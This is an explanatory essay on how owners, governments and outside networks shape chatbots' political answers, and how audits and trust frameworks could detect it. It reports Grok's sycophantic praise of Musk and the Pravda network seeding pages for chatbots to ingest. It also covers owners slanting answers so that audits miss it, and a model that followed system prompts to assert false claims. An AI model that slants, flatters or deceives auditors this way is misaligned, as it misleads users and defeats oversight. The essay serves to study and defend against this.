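In November 2025, Grok posted that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reports that Musk blamed "adversarial prompting" by users and that xAI appeared to be deleting the posts. By March 2026, the company was advertising Grok as free of liberal slant. *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* (Miller, 2026) describes how Musk and others posted Grok 4.20's answers on cultural issues beside those of its competitors.

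*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested whether Grok's politics had changed between versions. In 7,500 scripted conversations with six companies' systems, an imaginary user revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk, asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, Grok 3 shifted its answers towards the user's views, whether liberal or conservative. Grok 4.3 still did this for conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. Grok also adjusted its answers on gun control, which users had not mentioned earlier, to fit the politics it had inferred.

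Timoneda concludes that the newer version leans more conservative and adds that an average bias score would have missed the change. The result fits xAI's advertising, but it doesn't show whether anyone asked for this particular change, because outsiders usually can't tell which stage of development produced an answer.

xAI's model also writes an encyclopedia, Grokipedia, which went online in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared its biographies of American politicians with Wikipedia's. They used a program that reads each sentence and estimates the probability that its author supports conservatives, and the probability that the author supports liberals. An article's lean is the average difference between the two.

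In February 2026, Grokipedia's biographies leaned further right than Wikipedia's for 89 percent of 572 Republicans. For 590 Democrats the figure was 53 percent, and the average difference was close to zero. This looks like favouritism towards Republicans, but Koch and Posztos found a pattern that party alone doesn't explain. For politicians who had served in Congress, they compared the difference in lean with a score based on voting records, which runs roughly from −1 for the most liberal to +1 for the most conservative. On average, the difference was

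0.067 + 0.227 × the politician's score.

A conservative with a score of 0.6 moves 0.20 to the right, and a liberal with a score of −0.6 moves 0.07 to the left. A liberal with a score of −0.3 hardly moves. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia exaggerates politicians' positions instead of favouring a party, perhaps because the model writes about each politician in the voice of their supporters. But the formula also moves a politician with a score of zero 0.067 to the right, so conservatives' positions are exaggerated more than liberals'.

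Koch and Posztos also looked at whether the biographies reflected Musk's own interests. His political action committee, America PAC, had spent at least $100,000 on the races of 27 Republicans in the sample. Their biographies had moved right by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without its money. That gap could easily be chance, and they found no evidence that Musk had used the biographies to help particular candidates.

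Their program can't distinguish a biased author from one who accurately describes a politician's bias. Grokipedia's article on Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, calls him "A longstanding pro-life advocate" before saying that he signed an abortion ban. The program classified the writer of that sentence as a supporter of conservatives and the writer of Wikipedia's version as not one, with near certainty in both cases. A reader might think Grokipedia had just added a relevant fact.

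Grokipedia's slant can also reach people who never visit it. AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times by March 2026, so xAI's articles can influence what its competitors' chatbots say.

### What Chinese law requires

While Musk can order changes only at his own company, China's government sets rules for every company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert the state, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

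A Chinese technical standard issued in 2024 turned these duties into a test. A company must list at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them. The company must also list at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some on China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of those. A company therefore can't comply by having its chatbot avoid politics, because the chatbot has to give acceptable answers on some political subjects.

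The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put questions about Chinese politics to models from China and from elsewhere. The Chinese models refused more often, and when they did reply, their answers were shorter and less accurate. An audit that counts only refusals would miss the difference in the answers.

Waight and colleagues found that state media in the training text can also bias commercial models' answers in Chinese, so a biased answer may not be the result of censorship by the developer. Comparing Chinese and foreign models in the same language therefore gives better evidence of control than comparing one model's answers in two languages. Even then, the answers may differ because the companies trained their models on different text.

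The rules apply to services for the public in mainland China, but they can also affect users elsewhere. Companies such as DeepSeek release models that anyone can download, and these models retain any changes that post-training made to their answers about Taiwan or Tiananmen. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated about four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models it tested. Independent replication would be useful because the US government competes with China over AI.

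Once a model is public, however, the Chinese government can't stop others from changing it. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained further to answer questions the original avoided. People who use an app built on a Chinese model don't benefit from such changes unless the app's developer has made them, and they may not know which model the app uses.

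### The American order on "woke AI"

In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to be accurate and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order cited an example of what it aimed to prevent, an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in pictures.

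The Office of Management and Budget issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. It relies mainly on disclosure. Agencies are to ask vendors for documents about the model and its acceptable use, and for a way to report answers that break the principles. The order itself lets a company show compliance by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations, and it tells agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable.

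Supporters of the order can argue that the government is acting as a customer. An official who uses a chatbot to summarise evidence needs an accurate summary, and a hidden instruction to favour one side would be a defect no matter who wrote it. The order also leaves companies free to sell other products to the public, which is a large difference from Chinese law.

The main objection is that the government decides what counts as neutral. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma and lists related ideas, such as critical race theory, but has no comparable list of ideas from the right. A company that wants federal contracts therefore has more reason to worry about a left-wing slant than a right-wing one. It might also change the model it sells to everyone, since maintaining a separate version for the government costs money. Finding out whether this has happened would require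 comparing the same company's answers before and after the order, along with evidence of why they changed.

### Pages written for chatbots to find

Outsiders can try to influence a chatbot without owning it or regulating its owner. The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin channels in dozens of languages. The sites attract few human readers, and researchers suspect they are intended mainly for the software that collects text for language models and search tools.

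In 2025 NewsGuard tested leading chatbots on false claims that the network had spread and reported that the chatbots often repeated them. Academic researchers then ran their own test and found much lower rates, which they published in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review. They also found that chatbots mostly cited the network on subjects that reliable outlets had hardly covered.

The choice of questions can explain much of this disagreement. NewsGuard chose claims that the network had promoted and included leading questions, so its rate describes how chatbots perform under pressure. The academic result suggests that the network has little effect where good reporting exists. If so, publishing accurate pages on neglected subjects would help, but a user who asks about an obscure rumour before such pages exist would still be exposed to the network's claims.

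This test also mostly concerns what chatbots find when they search, so it doesn't measure the effect of state-controlled text in their training data.

### Slant that nobody ordered

A party or government can influence chatbots' answers without trying to. Miyazaki and Hall had five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI recommend a party to imaginary Japanese voters in a national election, for the ballot on which people choose a party instead of a candidate. The ballot had eleven parties, from the Communists to the far-right Sanseito. They varied the voters' sex, region and policy views, and collected 36,300 observations.

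Some models drew on the website of the Communist Party's newspaper, *Akahata*, and classified it as news media. According to Stanford FSI, Miyazaki and Hall found that such sources directly influenced the models' recommendations. Giving a model access to posts on X also moved its advice further to the left, the opposite of what someone who knew X only from American politics would expect. This could have happened without xAI or the Communist Party intending it.

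American audits often find a leftward lean too. A Stanford team had more than 10,000 Americans rate how 24 models from eight companies answered 30 political questions. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left on 18 of the questions. Republicans saw this slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw it in the models of seven.

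Agreement between the parties makes the finding hard to dismiss as partisan complaint. But the ratings measure how slanted the answers seem to readers, which can differ from how slanted they are. An accurate answer may sound left-wing or right-wing, depending on which side the evidence favours on that question.

*AI's Political Architecture*, written by one of the researchers for Free Systems, reports that Grok was the most left-wing model in the same audit. The audit covered major models released by late summer 2025, shortly after xAI had been pushing Grok's answers on X to the right. Both findings can be true because the *Times* measured how much Grok's answers changed, while the Stanford team compared models with one another. A model can move right and still be to the left of its competitors. The researchers may also have tested Grok without the instructions that xAI used on X.

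Questionnaire results are also hard to interpret. Timoneda reviews one study in which 25 of 26 models scored in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass, a popular online test, and another in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. A third found that the political character researchers assigned in the system prompt determined the answers, whichever model they used. Developers can also interfere with such tests. xAI's prompt for Grok 4, which *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces, allowed the model to ignore a user's demand for a particular format on subjective political questions, so an auditor who insisted on a yes or no might get a long answer instead.

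A single score for each model also hides differences between users. Timoneda's conversations about abortion show how large these can be.

| System | What it did when users asked about abortion |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT | Took the user's side, whatever the user's politics |
| Google's Gemma | Refused to take a position with anyone |
| Anthropic's Claude | Gave a position to 35% of strongly conservative users and to almost nobody else, without simply agreeing with them |
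| xAI's Grok | Agreed with conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers |

All of these systems agreed with users about whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so an inability to take sides doesn't explain their restraint on abortion. Timoneda calls the pattern a policy, which can mislead because the term covers both rules that developers write and habits that emerge in training. It is hard to believe that anyone at Anthropic decided to have its model answer a third of strong conservatives and almost no liberals.

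The same uncertainty applies to refusals. Timoneda cites a study by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot refused 90 percent of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19 percent in English. While such a gap would look like censorship in a Russian company's product, at Google it could have come from pressure, caution about a sensitive subject or a filter that worked badly in Russian. The percentages don't show which.

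The evidence of deliberate control is much stronger for Grok than for most slanted models because it goes beyond the slant itself. Musk announced what he wanted to change, xAI changed Grok's instructions soon afterwards, and the version without those instructions gave different answers. For China, the law and the technical standard show intent. An audit of political lean provides no evidence of intent, so it can identify a slant worth investigating but not who is responsible for it.

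### Attempts that would leave no trace

These cases show that some owners and governments have changed chatbots' political answers, but not that users' beliefs changed. The *Times* measured Grok's answers, and nobody compared the opinions of people who had read them with those of similar people who had not. Some users clearly resisted, since users were often the ones who noticed the changes and complained.

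The known cases are a biased sample, consisting mostly of clumsy attempts and openly declared ones. People caught xAI because Grok wrote about South Africa under unrelated posts, praised Hitler in public and displayed its searches for Musk's opinions. If an owner had a chatbot leave one argument out of its private answers about a tax, no single user would have a reason to suspect it. We can't tell from the known cases how many quieter attempts there have been, or whether any of them worked.

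## What justified trust in AI sources would require

A tenant who asks a chatbot about rent control can't see who has influenced its answers, and if the chatbot's owner did so carefully, she would find no sign of it. To have good reason to trust the chatbot, she has to rely mostly on engineers, companies and outside testers. She needs evidence that it answers questions like hers correctly, and separate evidence that nobody can secretly change its answers once she depends on them.

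*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) says that an AI system must show competence, falsifiability and virtuous behaviour to be worthy of trust. A competent system gets facts right, keeps them up to date and separates established fact from inference, opinion and speculation. Its answers are falsifiable if it gives its evidence and says what would change its conclusion, so that someone could prove it wrong. It behaves virtuously if it answers truthfully, admits the limits of its knowledge and corrects itself when the evidence changes. Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google, judge a system by how it behaves, so they don't have to settle whether it has beliefs.

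*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) asks whether a particular person has adequate grounds for relying on a particular answer. It sets three conditions besides accuracy. "Epistemic humility" requires the system to show where its competence ends and what the user should do about it. "Epistemic access" requires that the user be able to inspect the evidence and contest the answer. "Resistance to epistemic injustice" requires that the system not discount what people know or need because of who they are. A system has to reach a minimum on every condition, so excellent links to sources can't make up for overstated confidence. An average score would hide a failure on a single condition.

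### Confidence that matches accuracy

If a chatbot labelled each answer with its confidence, and 90 percent of the answers labelled "90 percent sure" were right, the tenant would know which answers to check. Testers can measure how accurate the labels are wherever they have the correct answers, and developers can encourage accurate labels by penalising wrong guesses in training and testing.

Current models fall short. According to research that Karnatak and colleagues cite, the confidence that models state in words tends to be high whether or not they are right. Better general performance doesn't solve the problem. On MetaMedQA, a medical benchmark, models with high scores on standard medical tests did not reliably identify questions where none of the listed answers was correct. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its newest models reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual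 questions less often than its predecessor. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was about the same.

The confidence label also has to be accurate when a user asks a follow-up question. In the case of the lawyers who cited rulings invented by ChatGPT, Karnatak and colleagues count two failures, because ChatGPT gave no warning when it produced the cases or when one of the lawyers asked whether they were real. A test of only the first answer would have missed the second failure.

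The main objection is that people dislike a source that keeps declining to answer. Karnatak also studied AVA-AI, a system that answers policy questions from a fixed collection of reports. When the collection held about 50 reports, AVA-AI declined 40 to 70 percent of questions, and users concluded that it wasn't very capable. After the collection grew to more than 4,000 World Bank reports, AVA-AI declined fewer than 10 percent, and users could read a refusal as a sign that the evidence was missing. A chatbot may therefore have to give good answers to most questions before people can learn anything from its refusals.

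### Answers that people can check

A link helps only if the page behind it supports the claim. Karnatak and colleagues discuss an evaluation of three legal research tools that link their answers to sources. In 17 to 33 percent of queries, the tools invented something or cited a source that didn't support the claim. When the cited case is real but doesn't support the claim, a lawyer has to read the case, work out whether the passage is binding and check that it is still good law to catch the error.

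Testers can measure how often a cited page supports the claim, and how often ordinary users find an unsupported claim in the time they have. Designers can make users pause and check the evidence when it is weak. In earlier research, requiring people to think about a question before they accepted an AI's advice reduced over-reliance. However, the pause does harm if it directs people to a misleading signal, such as a badly calibrated confidence score.

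Longer explanations can also raise trust without showing how the model reached its answer. Testers can check whether the evidence listed in an explanation supports the conclusion, but they can't yet reliably check whether the model used that evidence to reach it. Research on models' internal computations may eventually make this possible, though Marchal and colleagues warn that the methods used in this research may not work on the largest models.

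### Whether the answer depends on who asks

Testers can measure unequal treatment by changing only the user's stated identity. IatroBench, a medical test that Karnatak and colleagues describe, presented each of 22 clinical cases once as a patient's question and once as a doctor's. The five models in this comparison gave more complete guidance to the supposed doctors. In one example, a psychiatrist got detailed advice on safely reducing a drug dose, while a patient with the same problem got a generic referral. A housing researcher could do the same by asking about one eviction as a tenant and as a landlord's lawyer.

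Karnatak and colleagues allow a system to treat users differently if it is open about doing so and there is a good reason. They also admit that testing methods are least developed for this condition. It is less closely connected to justified belief than the other two conditions, since a chatbot could treat everyone equally and still be wrong. It matters most when a cautious answer leaves out something the user needs, because she may assume the answer is complete.

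| Requirement | How testers could measure it | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Share of right answers on one subject, with new tests as facts change | Subjects that nobody tests |
| Humility | Whether stated confidence matches accuracy, including after follow-up questions | Whether users act on it |
| Access | Share of unsupported claims that users find in a realistic time | Pages that the search passed over |
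| Falsifiability | Whether the listed evidence supports the conclusion | Whether that evidence produced the answer |
| Equal treatment | Differences when only the user's name or role changes | Knowledge missing from the training text |

Neither paper sets pass marks. Marchal and colleagues want the public to help decide how much error is acceptable in fields such as medicine and law.

### Published prompts and rules

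Developers can publish a model's system prompt and the rules they train it to follow. Anthropic publishes the prompt for its Claude app and some of the character traits it trains for, and OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) describes publishing the Model Spec as one way OpenAI tries to combat bias.

Outsiders can check a chatbot's answers against a rule its developer has published. According to *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic trains Claude to discuss subjects such as abortion without expressing personal opinions. In Timoneda's test, Claude nevertheless gave some strongly conservative users a position on abortion. Because the rule is public, people can point out that Claude didn't do what Anthropic had trained it to do, instead of arguing about whether taking a position was a fault.

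The usefulness of publishing prompts depends on the company's honesty and thoroughness, and xAI's public record left out the passage it blamed for Grok's praise of Hitler. A published prompt also applies to only one product. Anthropic notes that businesses building on Claude don't have to follow its standards of even-handedness and can configure the model to reflect their own values. A tenant using a housing app built on Claude would therefore learn little about the app from the prompt on Anthropic's website. Publishing a prompt also doesn't show how post-training changed the model.

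### Developers' tests of even-handedness

Anthropic's November 2025 test gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. Each pair covered one topic from opposing sides, such as Democratic and Republican health policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies. A model lost marks if it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and only bullet points for the other.

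| Model | Even-handedness score | Tested with a system prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

Anthropic considers the top four about equal. Later Claude models scored similarly in 2026, with Opus 4.7 at 95 percent and Sonnet 4.6 at 96 percent, according to TokenFeed's *Claude will help you vote impartially it promises*.

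A month before Anthropic's test, OpenAI published its own in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). The test used about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic that ranged from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, the worst scores for two older models were 0.138 and 0.107. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30 percent. Charged liberal questions drew more biased answers than charged conservative ones.

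OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT answers have nothing to do with politics, so a voter can't tell from this figure how often the political ones are biased. If one answer in 100 were political, an overall rate of 0.01 percent could mean that 1 percent of the political answers were biased.

Both companies wrote the questions and the marking rules, and both used their own models as graders. As precautions, Anthropic published its materials so that others could repeat the test and had GPT-5 grade a sample of the replies. GPT-5 and Anthropic's grader agreed on even-handedness 92 percent of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85 percent of the time. Anthropic's models also didn't come first, which counts a little against the suspicion that it designed the test to favor them.

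However, AI graders can agree and still be wrong, since they may miss the same errors. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply seemed helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. In the IatroBench study, an AI grader found no harm from missing information in 73 percent of the answers that a doctor had judged harmful. Those answers were medical, but leaving out information is also one of the easiest ways to slant a political answer.

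It is also unclear what the graders should look for. Anthropic acknowledges that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias". Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, objects that OpenAI never defines bias either and mostly tests whether ChatGPT avoids certain behaviours. That is slightly unfair, because the five faults amount to a working definition, but that definition omits factual inaccuracy. A chatbot could pass Anthropic's test for even-handedness by writing equally persuasive essays for and against the claim that rent control lowers controlled rents. A tenant who read both would be less well informed than one who learned that most studies support the claim.

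An average score can also hide a deliberate slant. If a model were completely one-sided on 3 of Anthropic's 150 topics and perfectly balanced on the rest, it would score 98 percent, higher than any model in the table. An owner who cared about a single ballot measure could slant the answers about it without noticeably changing the score.

### Independent audits

Outside auditors can choose the questions and grade the answers without the developer's involvement. The EBU and BBC's broadcasters did this for news, and Timoneda did it for political advice. Public exposure can also lead a company to act, as when xAI removed instructions that users had found in Grok's prompt. But auditors have their own interests and may choose questions that make chatbots look bad. Their results are more convincing when auditors with different interests reach them independently.

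Auditors should keep their questions secret until they have finished, because a developer who knew them could fix only those answers. They also need to repeat the audit with new questions. Suppose an owner slants the answers to 5 of the 1,000 political questions that people ask most. An auditor who picks 100 at random has a 41 percent chance of including at least one of the five. If she draws a new 100 every month, the chance rises to 96 percent after six months. She still has to recognise the slant, which is difficult if the answer only leaves something out.

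The auditor also has to test the chatbot that people use. The developers' own tests did not fully do this. Anthropic ran GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt, and OpenAI left out answers that draw on web searches. Companies also keep changing products after launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* warns that its safety scores are generally not directly comparable with those in earlier reports because the company's policies, graders and questions have changed.

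An auditor who gets special access to a company's AI can check whether the public gets the same version by asking the same questions through ordinary accounts. Suppose the auditor's version gives one-sided answers to 5 percent of questions and the public version to 15 percent. With 200 questions each, she would expect about 10 one-sided answers from her version and 30 from the public one, a gap that would rarely occur by chance. She would need accounts with different locations and histories to catch a company that slants answers only for some users.

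Marchal and colleagues suggest giving AI systems a secure digital identity label that could include the owner and the model version. They also want companies to log significant updates publicly, which would show when an audit had gone out of date. Neither proposal has a record of success. A label that identified only the model would not show a change to the system prompt. Marchal and colleagues also warn that detailed records of who made what could help governments or companies spy on people.

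To find out why an AI's answer changed, researchers would need access that ordinary accounts don't provide, including access to old versions of the model and records of its training. Companies may refuse to protect their trade secrets. Karnatak and colleagues accept that companies can't always disclose everything, but say that when they don't, nobody should present the system as trustworthy for high-stakes use unless there is another way to audit it or contest its answers.

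### Keeping a record of right and wrong answers

People in Jones and colleagues' experiments learned which assistant to rely on only when they found out the correct answers. An individual tenant rarely gets that feedback, but a law clinic that advises hundreds of tenants could check a random sample of a chatbot's answers and tell its clients the results.

The rarer the errors, the more answers a clinic has to check. If a chatbot is wrong 10 percent of the time, 30 random answers will all be right only about 4 percent of the time. A clinic that finds no errors in 30 answers can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 10 percent. To be equally confident that it is below 1 percent, the clinic would have to check about 300. It would have to repeat the check whenever the developer changed the model in a way that could affect housing answers.

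Developers could also supply feedback. Marchal and colleagues want them to retract answers that prove false. A company that keeps its users' conversations could go further and notify the people who received a wrong answer, such as Pennsylvania voters who asked Gemini for the mail-in ballot deadline. The company would have to be willing to draw attention to its mistakes, and to help those voters, the notice would have to arrive before the deadline.

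### A second source

A user who can't check an answer herself can ask another source. How much this helps depends on whether the two sources make the same mistakes. Suppose two chatbots each get 10 of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 1 question. If they miss the same 10 questions, both will be wrong on all 10.

| How their errors relate | Both right | They disagree | Both wrong | Right when they agree |
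|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 81 | 18 | 1 | 98.8% |
| Half of each one's errors are shared | 85 | 10 | 5 | 94.4% |
| All errors are shared | 90 | 0 | 10 | 90% |

Suppose a user asks two chatbots the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and each has a 10 percent chance of getting any question wrong. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on has only about a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and she can look further into the roughly 18 questions on which they disagree. If their errors are identical, the second chatbot gives her no new information, though she may feel more certain because the two always agree.

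Users can't easily tell how often two chatbots make the same mistakes, so they are safer checking an answer against a source that got its information in another way. To check an eviction deadline, a tenant could read the city's ordinance or call a legal advice line. This takes longer than asking another chatbot, so she is most likely to do it when a mistake would be serious.

### Interfaces that show several answers

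Designers could save users that effort by showing more than one answer at once. Ghosh and colleagues propose a chatbot with several personas, such as a sceptic, an optimist and a fact-checker, that answer side by side. The user would have to compare their answers instead of accepting a single one.

AI personas usually run on the same model, so several of them don't count as separate sources. If the model's training text gives the wrong date for a law, all of them may repeat the error. They may also disagree less than real people would. Ghosh and colleagues cite a study in which models simulated the views of 277 professional philosophers and produced agreement on questions that the philosophers themselves disagree about.

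An interface that sent each question to models from different companies would come closer to offering a second source, and would make it harder for one company to slant everything the user reads. But whoever ran the interface would choose the models and the order of their answers, and experiments with search rankings suggest that the order of results can influence undecided voters.

There is little evidence on how people would use such interfaces. Ghosh and colleagues review a study of 94 university students in which those whose chatbot asked probing questions scored higher on their research projects than those with an ordinary chatbot. This suggests that people can benefit from having to think, but the chatbot had only one voice. In another experiment, a group of AI agents changed people's opinions on subjects such as self-driving cars more than a single agent did. A slanted panel of agents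 could therefore be more persuasive than a slanted chatbot, while looking more balanced.

### Accuracy now and control later

Most of these remedies deal with error, but a chatbot that passed every accuracy test could still become a captured source. Suppose auditors find in September that a chatbot answers 99 percent of housing questions correctly. In October, its operator adds a line to the system prompt telling it to oppose a rent-control measure. The September result is still true of the version the auditors tested, but they haven't tested the one people now use. The good record even helps the operator, because people are easier to mislead once they have learned to trust the chatbot.

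A model trained to refuse dishonest instructions would offer some protection, but not much against its developer, who can train it differently. It would also offer incomplete protection against other companies that write system prompts. Anthropic's system card reports that Mythos 5.1 followed system prompts that told it to assert false claims more often than other recent Claude models did when it judged the harm to be low. Such a company might be able to present a political slant as harmless.

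Protection from an owner's control over a chatbot has to come from people the owner doesn't command. Auditors who keep testing the chatbot can help users learn of changes sooner, and independent rivals give users an alternative. Publishing every change to the prompt makes it riskier for the owner to order a change secretly, if outsiders can confirm that the published prompt is the one in use. None of these measures makes the chatbot more accurate. A company could publish everything and favour no party, and its chatbot could still give the wrong eviction deadline.

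How much a user needs protection against mistakes, and how much against deliberate falsification, depends on her question. A tenant who asks about an eviction deadline mainly has to worry about mistakes, because few people would gain from falsifying it, and she can check the answer against the city's ordinance. If she asks about a rent-control measure in the week before the vote, the chatbot's record from last month should reassure her much less, because its owner has the most to gain from changing the answer just before the vote.
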